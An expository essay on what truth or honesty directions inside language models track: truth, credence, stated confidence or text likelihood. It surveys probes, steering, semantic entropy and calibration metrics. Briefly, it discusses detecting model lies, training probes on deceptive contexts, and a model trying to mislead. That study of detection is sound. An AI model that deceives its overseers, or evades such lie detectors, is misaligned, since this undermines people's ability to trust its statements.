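# Internal credence, expressed confidence and truth in language models: what a truth or honesty direction tracks

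## Truth, credence and expressed confidence: what each is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. A chat assistant writes by drawing tokens from these probabilities, one at a time. Some of what it writes is false, and readers can seldom tell from the tone, so researchers have looked for signs of truth and falsehood inside the network. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed simple true and false statements to the LLaMA-2 models and found that the internal states for the two kinds separate along a straight line. The same line often, but not always, works for other topics. Researchers call such a line a truth direction. They call it an honesty direction when they propose using it to detect whether a model's output matches its beliefs,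 or to make the output match them.

Finding a direction that separates two sets of sentences is easier than determining which difference between them it tracks. A true statement is usually also one to which a model trained on a lot of text would assign a high probability of being true, and one that people word confidently. To find out whether a direction tracks truth, credence or expressed confidence, we have to distinguish the three and measure each separately.

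### One claim, three properties

The claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia has a truth value that doesn't depend on what any person or model thinks. In this case, the claim is true. A speaker's credence is her degree of belief in the claim, from 0 to 1. She may be 95% sure of it, or she may lean towards Sydney and give Canberra one chance in five. Her expressed confidence is how strongly she commits to the claim in what she says. "It's Canberra" expresses more confidence than "Canberra, perhaps?", where "perhaps" is a hedge, a word that weakens her commitment. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe credences as mental states and find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have them. "The model's credence" therefore means the degree of belief it has in a claim, if it has one.

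The three properties can combine in eight ways. Suppose someone asks our speaker for the capital of Australia. In the table, "believed" means that her credence in her answer is 0.95, and "doubted" means that it is 0.2. Her answer is right if it is true, she is sincere if she does not present something she doubts as her belief, and she is suitably confident if her wording matches her credence.

| Answer | Her credence | Wording | Right? | Sincere? | Suitably confident? |
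|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (Canberra) | Believed | Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True (Canberra) | Believed | Hedged | Yes | Yes, though she holds back | No, too weak |
| True (Canberra) | Doubted | Firm | Yes, in spite of herself | No | No, too strong |
| True (Canberra) | Doubted | Hedged | Yes, as a guess | Yes | Yes |
| False (Sydney) | Believed | Firm | No | Yes, an honest mistake | Yes, for what she believes |
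| False (Sydney) | Believed | Hedged | No | Yes, though she holds back | No, too weak |
| False (Sydney) | Doubted | Firm | No | No, a lie | No, too strong |
| False (Sydney) | Doubted | Hedged | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column compares the speaker's expressed confidence with her credence. If it used the facts instead, a firm "Sydney" would be overconfident even if she believed it, and a firm "Canberra" would be fine even if she doubted it. Views on what an honesty direction should track differ on which comparison to use, among other things.

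Collections of easy true and false statements tend to fill only two of the eight rows: firmly worded truths that the model presumably believes, and firmly worded falsehoods that it presumably doubts. Marks and Tegmark used only statements that their models very likely understood, because they wanted to study how a model represents truth without also testing how much it knows. That is a sensible reason, but in such data truth value and credence vary together, and the firmness of the wording doesn't vary.

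### Text likelihood

There is a fourth quantity, which is easy to mistake for credence because a model supplies it directly. Text likelihood is the probability that a model gives to a string of words. One multiplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

P(string) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This probability shrinks with every added word. Keeling and Street calculate that fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014, which is nobody's degree of belief in what the words say. The usual fix is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them up. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this fix in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification despite some empirical success.

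String probability has larger problems than its dependence on length. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of one answer take probability from each other. If a model splits its probability between "computer" and "PC", each string gets less probability than the answer they share. A likely string can also be false. When Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-70B the opening "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country to follow was "France". Text likelihood and truth value correlated at 0.85 over their statements that place a city in a country, but at −0.63 over the same statements with "not" inserted. A probe that has learned only which text is likely would therefore look like an excellent truth detector on the original statements and fail on the negated ones.

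### Activations, probes and steering

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them. These numbers, called activations, are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space. If the points for one kind of text lie further along the arrow than the points for another kind, the direction separates the two.

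A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on these activations while leaving the model itself alone. The researcher runs labelled statements through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token (Marks and Tegmark often used the full stop that ends the statement), and fits a weight for each number in the list. A linear probe then scores a new activation x by a weighted sum:

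score(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the direction, b is a constant that sets the cut-off, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The simplest way to get θ is the difference in means, which is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the true statements average (1.5, 0.5) and the false ones (−1.5, −0.5), then θ is (3, 1). With b at zero, a new statement at (1, 0.5) gets a weighted sum of 3.5 and a score of 0.97. This score measures only how far the activation lies towards the "true" examples. Although it looks like a probability that the statement is true, the calculation doesn't show that it is the model's credence.

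Logistic regression, the standard alternative, finds the weights that best predict the labels. This can tilt the direction away from the feature of interest to reduce interference from another feature that overlaps with it. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and that their directions had a larger causal effect on the model's output.

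What a probe learns depends on its training labels. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting models and labels activations by whether the model's forecast turned out correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) labels them by whether the model's repeated answers to a question disagree. The training methods are nearly the same but the probes predict different things, so readers learn very little from the word "probe" alone.

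Steering uses a direction the other way round. While the model runs, one adds a multiple of the direction r to its activations h:

h ← h + α·r

The sign of α determines whether the activations move along the direction (positive) or against it (negative), and the researcher observes how the output changes. A successful probe shows that researchers can extract the information from the activations. If steering along the same direction also changes the output in the expected way, that is evidence that the network itself uses the direction.

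### Stand-ins for credence

Researchers cannot measure a model's credence directly, so they compute proxies and hope that these track it. Each proxy rests on an assumption about how belief would affect the model's behaviour.

The most direct measure is token probability. The usual form, given in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, excluding the question and any reasoning before it. This assumes that uncertainty about the words is uncertainty about the fact. The assumption fails when a model wavers between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which are the same answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by listing the possible answers under letters, so that the model only has to produce "(A)" or "(B)" and can't choose between paraphrases. In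 that format their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but questions outside exams rarely come with lettered options.

A second approach is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). Other tokens always get some of the probability, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing P(True) by the sum of P(True) and P(False). If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, the corrected figure is 0.75.

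Keeling and Street doubt that any such formula works. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by giving 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably". "Probably" is also a valid answer and expresses its own degree of belief, so there is no obvious way to combine the two figures. The probabilities also change when the question is reworded. P(True) therefore assumes that one phrasing of the question and one pair of answer words reveal the belief better than others. Kadavath and colleagues add that models tend to find their own samples more plausible, which makes self-evaluation harder.

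Measuring credence by agreement among samples doesn't require special answer words. If a model is asked the same question a hundred times and seventy answers name Canberra, its credence in that answer is estimated at about 0.7. The result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. If Canberra and Sydney have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at the normal temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and doubling it changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights or, presumably, whatever it believes. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, is the least arbitrary choice because the model learned its probabilities under those conditions.

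They also note that nobody has explained why credence should show up in how often an answer is given, and I think this is the more serious worry. A person who is 70% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra says "Canberra" every time she is asked, rather than saying "Sydney" three times in ten.

Semantic entropy refines the idea of agreement by measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

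1. Sample several answers to the question (they used ten).
2. Group answers that mean the same, by checking with a language model whether each answer implies the other.
3. Add up the probability P(c) of each group c and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Ten different wordings of "Canberra" form one group, so the semantic entropy is 0, whereas the entropy over the exact strings, counted equally, would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Seven answers of Canberra and three of Sydney give a semantic entropy of 0.61. The procedure can group answers incorrectly. In one of their examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year. The procedure counted these as different meanings, so the entropy was high even though the answers agreed.

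Farquhar and colleagues used the AUROC to test how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over thirty combinations of model and task, semantic entropy reached 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning.

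The paper acknowledges that the method detects answers that are wrong and arbitrary, but not answers that are wrong in the same way every time. Semantic entropy is 0 whether a model answers "Sydney" in all ten samples or "Canberra" in all ten. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors, counting a wrong answer as self-consistent if fifteen further samples all meant the same thing. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two question sets, which is near or below chance. On errors that varied from sample to sample, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but on science questions the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew from a few billion to about seventy billion parameters.

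In these cases semantic entropy fails to detect the error, but it can still measure credence correctly. If the model really does believe that Sydney is the capital, an entropy of zero is right to indicate no uncertainty. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times out of ten also gets an entropy of zero, but that value has little to do with its confidence in any answer.

Empirical accuracy over repeated samples is one step further from belief, because calculating it requires an answer key. Kadavath and colleagues sample a model's answers at temperature 1 and use the fraction that are correct as the ground truth for whether the model knows the answer. For the model that always says "Sydney", agreement is 1 and empirical accuracy is 0. Using accuracy as a stand-in for credence assumes that the model believes what is true to the extent that it answers correctly, and this assumption is in question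 whenever a model might hold a false belief.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons with conflicting results on whether token probabilities, sample agreement or the model's stated confidence works best. It also reports that the ranking of stated and token confidence can change with how they are measured, even for the same answers.

### Measures of expressed confidence

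The simplest way to measure expressed confidence is to ask the model for a number, called its verbal confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* follows each answer with the request "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" and discards replies that are not a number from 0 to 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* describes a variant in which the model gives its two best guesses and a probability for each. Verbal confidence depends heavily on the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and an option to answer or pass, with two points off for a wrong answer. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, which suggests that the formats do not all measure one stable quantity. Nearly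 nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, but in more than a quarter of those cases the model passed when given the option.

People rarely ask for a number in conversation, so confidence has to be judged from the wording. Counting hedges is easy but crude, because "almost certainly" and "I rather doubt it" contain about the same amount of hedging but convey opposite views. Fixed lists that assign each phrase a value do better but cover few phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, criticise earlier work for relying on a list of 18. They had people rate 10,000 model-written expressions of uncertainty from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, against 13 or 14 for GPT-5 when prompted for a score. The benchmark is probably easier than real conversation, because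 Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average for each level of confidence, about 12,800 of 50,000. Ordinary readers will therefore disagree about a phrase more than these figures suggest.

Both methods try to approximate something that one can define directly, namely the effect on a listener. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), whose *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* looks for a direction that governs hedging, define the uncertainty that an utterance U expresses about a claim P in a context C as

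1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr is the probability that a listener gives to the claim after hearing the utterance. Expressed confidence is then simply Pr(P | U, C). "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves the listener less sure than "Bournemouth" does. In practice a second language model plays the listener and scores each answer. The definition needs a listener with no knowledge of her own, which is easy to overlook. Someone who knows that the capital is Canberra will give "Sydney" a low probability however firmly the speaker says it, and the measure would then pick up truth value through the back door. The same goes for a judge model that happens to know the answer.

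### Calibration, the Brier score and resolution

Once a confidence signal is a number, one can compare it with the facts. A signal is calibrated if claims held at 70% are true 70% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the fraction correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

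ECE = Σ n(b)/N × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N the number overall, acc(b) the fraction correct and conf(b) the average confidence.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and one confident error costs more than several timid ones. The score splits into three parts:

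Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration part, the average squared gap between confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the fraction correct in each bin and the overall success rate. It is high when the signal sorts answers into groups with very different success rates. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the failure rate. It depends on the questions and answers, not on the confidence signal. The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise.

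Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. One signal is 0.6 for every answer. Another is 0.9 for five of the answers, all of which are right, and 0.3 for the other five, of which one is right.

| | Always 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |
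| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The constant signal is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which answers to trust. The other signal is far more informative, even though it is slightly underconfident at the top of its range and overconfident at the bottom.

Something close to this happens with real models. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals, the models answered 28% correctly. Verbal confidence (the five labels, after conversion to probabilities and recalibration) was better calibrated than sample agreement, with a calibration error of 0.037 against 0.070. But it had lower resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It was usually close to the base rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.5.

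These scores all compare a confidence signal with truth value, and none of their formulas includes credence. Keeling and Street cite a warning from researchers that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. So a model can be well calibrated even if the confidence it states has no connection to anything it believes.

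## The view that the direction tracks truth, and the test against merely likely text

On the view that a direction should track truth, the best readout is the one that sorts true claims from false ones. A readout of the model's credence is second best because it would share the model's mistakes. Someone who asks a language model whether two drugs are safe together wants to know whether they are, and the model's opinion is useful to her only as a guide to the facts. Truth is also a more practical target because researchers can look up facts, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and label many claims without a theory of what it means for a model to believe something.

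*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why a network that predicts text would represent truth. It uses a toy world in which each training text makes two claims. Usually both are correct, but in a small share of texts random errors replace the facts in both. A network can therefore predict the second claim better if it works out from the first whether the text is reliable. Networks trained on these texts develop the same linear separation of true from false that researchers find in large models. Real text resembles the toy world to the extent that writers who get one thing right tend to get the next thing right too.

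The main evidence for the view is that probes trained on one topic can transfer to another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and similar ones using "smaller", then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes were more than 95% accurate with each of three training methods. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each contains both true and false ones.

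Marks and Tegmark also had evidence that the model uses the activations they probed. They gave the 13B model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of replacements moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those where the model was about to answer. They trained their probes on the activations at the end of the statement.

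### Why negation separates truth from likely text

A direction that tracked text likelihood would pass many of the same tests as one that tracked truth, but it would fail on negated statements. Adding "not" to the statement that Paris is in France makes it false, but the familiar pairing of the two names still makes the sentence likely. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and text likelihood drops from 0.85 to −0.63 when the statements about cities are negated, and from 0.95 to −0.89 when the Spanish translations are.

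| Statement | True? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Poland. | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Poland. | Yes | No |

Training on both kinds of statement makes the direction depend much less on likelihood. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first for truth and the second for likelihood, with the following averages.

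| Training data | Average of true statements | Average of false statements | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (2, 4) |
| Negated only | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (2, −4) |
| Both, in equal numbers | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |

The affirmative direction (2, 4) points mostly along likelihood. On this direction, the average true negated statement scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and the average false one scores +6, so the ranking is reversed. When the training data include both affirmative and negated statements, the likelihood parts cancel and only truth remains. In real data the cancellation is less exact because 0.85 and −0.63 differ in magnitude.

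Whether one direction works for both affirmative and negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both kinds of statement.

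Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described in 2024. The general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while the other reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. So an early-layer "truth direction" can separate true from false nearly perfectly on its own data while tracking something closer to whether a city and a country belong together.

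*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds that the affirmative direction and the general direction become more alike as models become more capable. This supports the truth view because it suggests that the failures on negation belong to weaker models and earlier layers. A more serious problem for this view is that Poulis and colleagues' probes transferred much less well to statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. These statements are true or false in the same way as simple ones about Paris, so a general truth direction should work on them too. The direction that transfers well seems to be mainly one for facts that the model can recall.

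### The "likely" dataset

A direction that separates true from false negated statements can't be tracking likelihood alone. To see how a direction for likelihood would behave, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", which has become the model for controls of this kind. They had LLaMA-13B, a predecessor of the models under study, generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens with no prompt. Each text ends in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. One of the likely texts describes a market report on sweaters and breaks off after "This study covers the latent demand outlook for".

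Texts like this contain no factual claim that the last token could make true or false, so a probe trained to separate the two kinds of ending learns about likelihood from labels that carry no information about truth. Such probes were accurate on the affirmative Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth are very strongly correlated, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent information relevant to truth beyond how plausible the text is.

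The conclusion is sound, but the control tests only one version of the likelihood hypothesis. The 100th most likely token is often an odd way to continue a sentence, as in a question about Python that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together". "The city of Paris is in Poland", by contrast, is a normal sentence that pairs the wrong names. A direction that tracks odd endings may differ from one that tracks unfamiliar pairings, so showing that the first fails to detect truth doesn't entirely rule out the second. The negated statements do more to rule it out, because the false ones contain the familiar pairings.

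### Steering with the likely direction

The results from steering are less tidy. Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled Spanish translations and then a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They measured the probability difference PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), first without steering and then after adding a direction to the activations of false statements. The effect is the share of the gap between false and true statements that the steering closes:

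effect = (PD of false statements after steering − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. If PD averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and steering raises the average for false ones to 0.32, the effect is 1.12 / 1.6 = 0.70. To push true statements towards FALSE, they subtracted the direction and swapped the roles of true and false in the formula.

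| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller", difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" texts, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| "Likely" texts, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

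In the 13B model, steering with the likely direction had 0.70 and 0.54 of the full effect, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark describe the likely direction as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth directions. But in this model it had a larger effect than one of them, the direction from number comparisons, even though probes trained on those comparisons classify the same translations almost perfectly. They list the strength of the likely direction among the questions they could not answer.

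They suggest the choice of test statements may be responsible. All the steering results come from the affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. If the model judges a translation partly by how expected it is, pushing the activations towards "expected" will also push the answer towards TRUE. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations would have been more informative, because the expected statements there are mostly false.

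Another possibility is that the likely direction overlaps with the truth direction. Suppose, in the two-number example, that the likely direction is (1, 4), which is mostly likelihood with a little truth. As a probe, it gets the average negated statements backwards, scoring the true ones −7 and the false ones +7. But adding it to the average false affirmative statement gives (−1, −2) + (1, 4) = (0, 2), which moves the first number halfway from its false value of −1 to its true value of 1. If the later layers use only the first number, steering would have half the full effect. A direction can therefore be useless for detecting truth on some statements and still change the model's verdicts about what is true.

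The size of the push also matters. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false training statement to that of the average true one. For a difference-in-means probe, this step is the whole gap between the two averages, but for a logistic regression probe it is only the part of the gap that lies along the probe's direction, which is half as long if the two directions are 60 degrees apart. Some of the advantage of difference in means over logistic regression in the table could therefore come from a larger push. The table also includes no random direction of equal length, which would show how much disturbance alone changes the verdicts.

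In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) later compared a range of directions in three models from different families. The range started at the difference in means, which they then adjusted by increasing amounts for how widely the activations spread within each class. They scaled each push so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing. When they repeated the comparison across layers, they found the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

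A direction that detects a property well may not be the one that changes it most, even when every push causes the same disturbance. This makes the strange result from the "likely" texts less surprising but doesn't explain it, because Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with a direction for likely text. The evidence against the likelihood hypothesis comes from the probes, and the steering results don't rule out that the models treat statements as true partly because they are plausible.

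### Controls for wording and plausibility

A probe might also pick up shortcuts in the wording of its training data. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), the truth probes Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately wording alone can separate true statements from false ones. He trained classifiers only on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without a language model, and tested them on the same transfers as Marks and Tegmark's probes. The table gives their accuracy alongside that of the difference-in-means probes for the 13B and 70B models.

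| Training data | Test data | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the classifiers that use only wording score 0.49 and 0.50, which is chance, while the probes score 0.96 to 0.99. Garg expresses such results as the share of the gap between the wording-only score and a perfect score that a probe closes. In the first row that is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. The probes therefore did not get what they transfer from word patterns in the training statements.

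The other two rows show how much the results depend on training with opposites. Within either set of number comparisons, wording alone predicts the truth value with 97% to 99% accuracy. The numbers run from 51 to 99, so a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. The cue reverses when "smaller" replaces "larger", so the wording classifier's accuracy falls to zero when it is trained on one set and tested on the other. The 13B probe did hardly better, at 0.07. The larger model did much better on this transfer but worse on the negated cities, so greater capability doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on one kind of statement will work on its opposite.

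Garg's baseline has no information about which city is in which country or which words a language model predicts next, so it can rule out shortcuts in the wording but not text likelihood. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) addressed likelihood without using negation. Azaria and Mitchell had made the false statements in their dataset by inserting random wrong facts, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues replaced these with falsehoods that were plausible by the model's own perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token and is lower for likelier text. They accepted a false statement only if its perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one, and many of the false statements were likelier than the true ones.

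The test used small neural networks, which can pick up more complicated patterns than a single direction can, and evaluated them on topics absent from the training data. At layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, average accuracy was 0.74 for networks trained on the old dataset and 0.77 for networks trained on the new one, compared with 0.83 when both training and testing used the old data. Most of the signal therefore remained after the likelihood cue was removed. Part of the drop may have nothing to do with likelihood, because a plausible falsehood is also harder to recognise as false. With the new training data, accuracy ranged from 0.93 on cities to 0.63 on animals, and some topics had little more than a hundred sentences.

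In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did the reverse by changing the likelihood of statements while keeping their meaning. They added typos, rearranged sentences to sound like the film character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each version, so a failure could not come merely from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as the text's perplexity rose. The same decline appeared in all four model families, even on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

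This result counts against the view that the probes' output depends only on whether a statement is true. Misspelling a claim about Paris doesn't change whether it is true, but the activations separate true claims from false ones less well when the claims contain typos. The result doesn't show that the probes were detecting likelihood, however. The typos make both true and false statements unlikely, so likelihood alone gives a probe little help in telling them apart.

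### Why truth and credence still coincide

None of these controls distinguishes truth from credence. Marks and Tegmark's models presumably assigned high credence to nearly all the true statements and low credence to nearly all the false ones, so a truth direction and a credence direction would classify the statements almost identically. Adding "not" doesn't help, because a model that assigns high credence to "Paris is in France" will normally assign low credence to "Paris is not in France".

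Marks and Tegmark similarly concede that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", "verifiable" or "believed by educated people". For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, but hardly anyone believes it either, and anyone can refute it with an atlas.

The same problem appears whenever two properties always occur together in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes trained only on contexts in which the model complies with its instructions. In these contexts, the true answer can also be the answer the instructions call for, so a probe may learn either one. The paper's remedy is to train on deceptive contexts as well, if labelled examples exist. Similarly, distinguishing truth from credence requires claims that the model is wrong about.

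One comparison has partly separated truth from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies Marks and Tegmark's kind of probe to models playing characters, and warns that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The test statements include falsehoods that people of a past era believed and falsehoods that they did not. A direction that separates these two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe is not simply detecting that someone once believed a claim. But a model with modern knowledge presumably gives both kinds of falsehood low credence, so truth and the model's own credence agree here too.

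Servedio and colleagues' second dataset comes closer to separating truth from what the model believes. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept only the questions it answered correctly about half the time. They then trained networks to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Average accuracy on Llama 2-7B was only 0.56 to 0.59, depending on the layer. A direction that tracked the facts should have separated these answers easily. A low score would be expected if the activations reflect only what the model believes, because the model was about as likely to give a wrong answer as a right one. The result is suggestive at best, since Servedio and colleagues think the varied and nuanced content of trivia questions may also have made the task harder.

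### What a probe trained on truth labels estimates

Poulis and colleagues write the output of a logistic regression probe as p(y = 1 | h), the probability that a statement's label is "true" given the activation h. The formula is correct, but it gives the probability that an observer who has seen the labels would assign. Training fits the probe's outputs to the labels, so a score of 0.8 means roughly that 80% of the training statements with similar activations were labelled true. Haller and colleagues state that their labels record whether a statement is true of the world, not whether it agrees with any hidden beliefs.

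Bayes' rule shows how much this estimate depends on the observer's data. If π is the share of true statements in the data, then

Pr(true | h) = π · f(h | true) / (π · f(h | true) + (1 − π) · f(h | false))

where f(h | true) and f(h | false) say how common the activation is among true and among false statements. Suppose that a certain activation is four times as common among true statements. If half the training statements are true, the correct estimate is 0.80. If only one in ten is true, it is 0.4 / 1.3, or about 0.31. The model is the same in both cases, and so is its activation on the statement in question. Its credence can't have changed because a researcher collected different examples.

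In logistic regression, a change in the share of true statements mainly alters the constant b and leaves the direction θ nearly unchanged. Other changes can also shift the scores without changing the direction. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on bare statements, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that such a probe can perform poorly when the statements appear in a chat. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that in its own experiments the chat format shifted only the offset, not the direction, so it compares scores with one another instead of interpreting their absolute values.

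The direction might rank statements by the model's credence even if its scores don't match that credence, but training on truth labels doesn't ensure this. Suppose a model is 95% sure of one claim about geography and one about chemistry. Of the claims it holds with that confidence, 95% are true in geography but only 60% in chemistry. The activations also contain the topic, since the model has to represent what a sentence is about. A truth probe predicts better if it gives the chemistry claims lower scores, so training will adjust the direction to do this. The two claims then get different scores even though the model is equally sure of both.

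Some researchers nonetheless interpret a probe's output as the model's belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to classify statements as true, false or neither, and calibrates their probabilities on separate data. It counts a statement as one of the model's beliefs whenever a probe classifies it as true. On this definition, the model can have false beliefs, because the probe's classification can differ from the label. But such a difference might also be an error by the probe. Calibrating a probe against truth labels also makes its probabilities more accurate about truth without bringing them closer to the model's credence.

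If a model is overconfident about chemistry, a probe score that corrects for the model's track record is more useful than the model's own opinion for finding out what is true. But a low score is poor evidence that the model is being dishonest. If the model firmly asserts a chemistry claim it is 95% sure of, it is saying what it believes, even if the probe gives the claim a score of 0.6 because such claims often turn out to be wrong.

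## The view that an honesty direction should track the model's credence

On the credence view, an honesty direction should track how strongly the model believes a claim, whether or not the claim is true. When a model firmly asserts a false claim because it believes the claim, it is making an honest mistake, but a detector that compares its statements with the facts would flag the mistake as a lie. The same detector would miss a model that tried to mislead but told the truth by accident.

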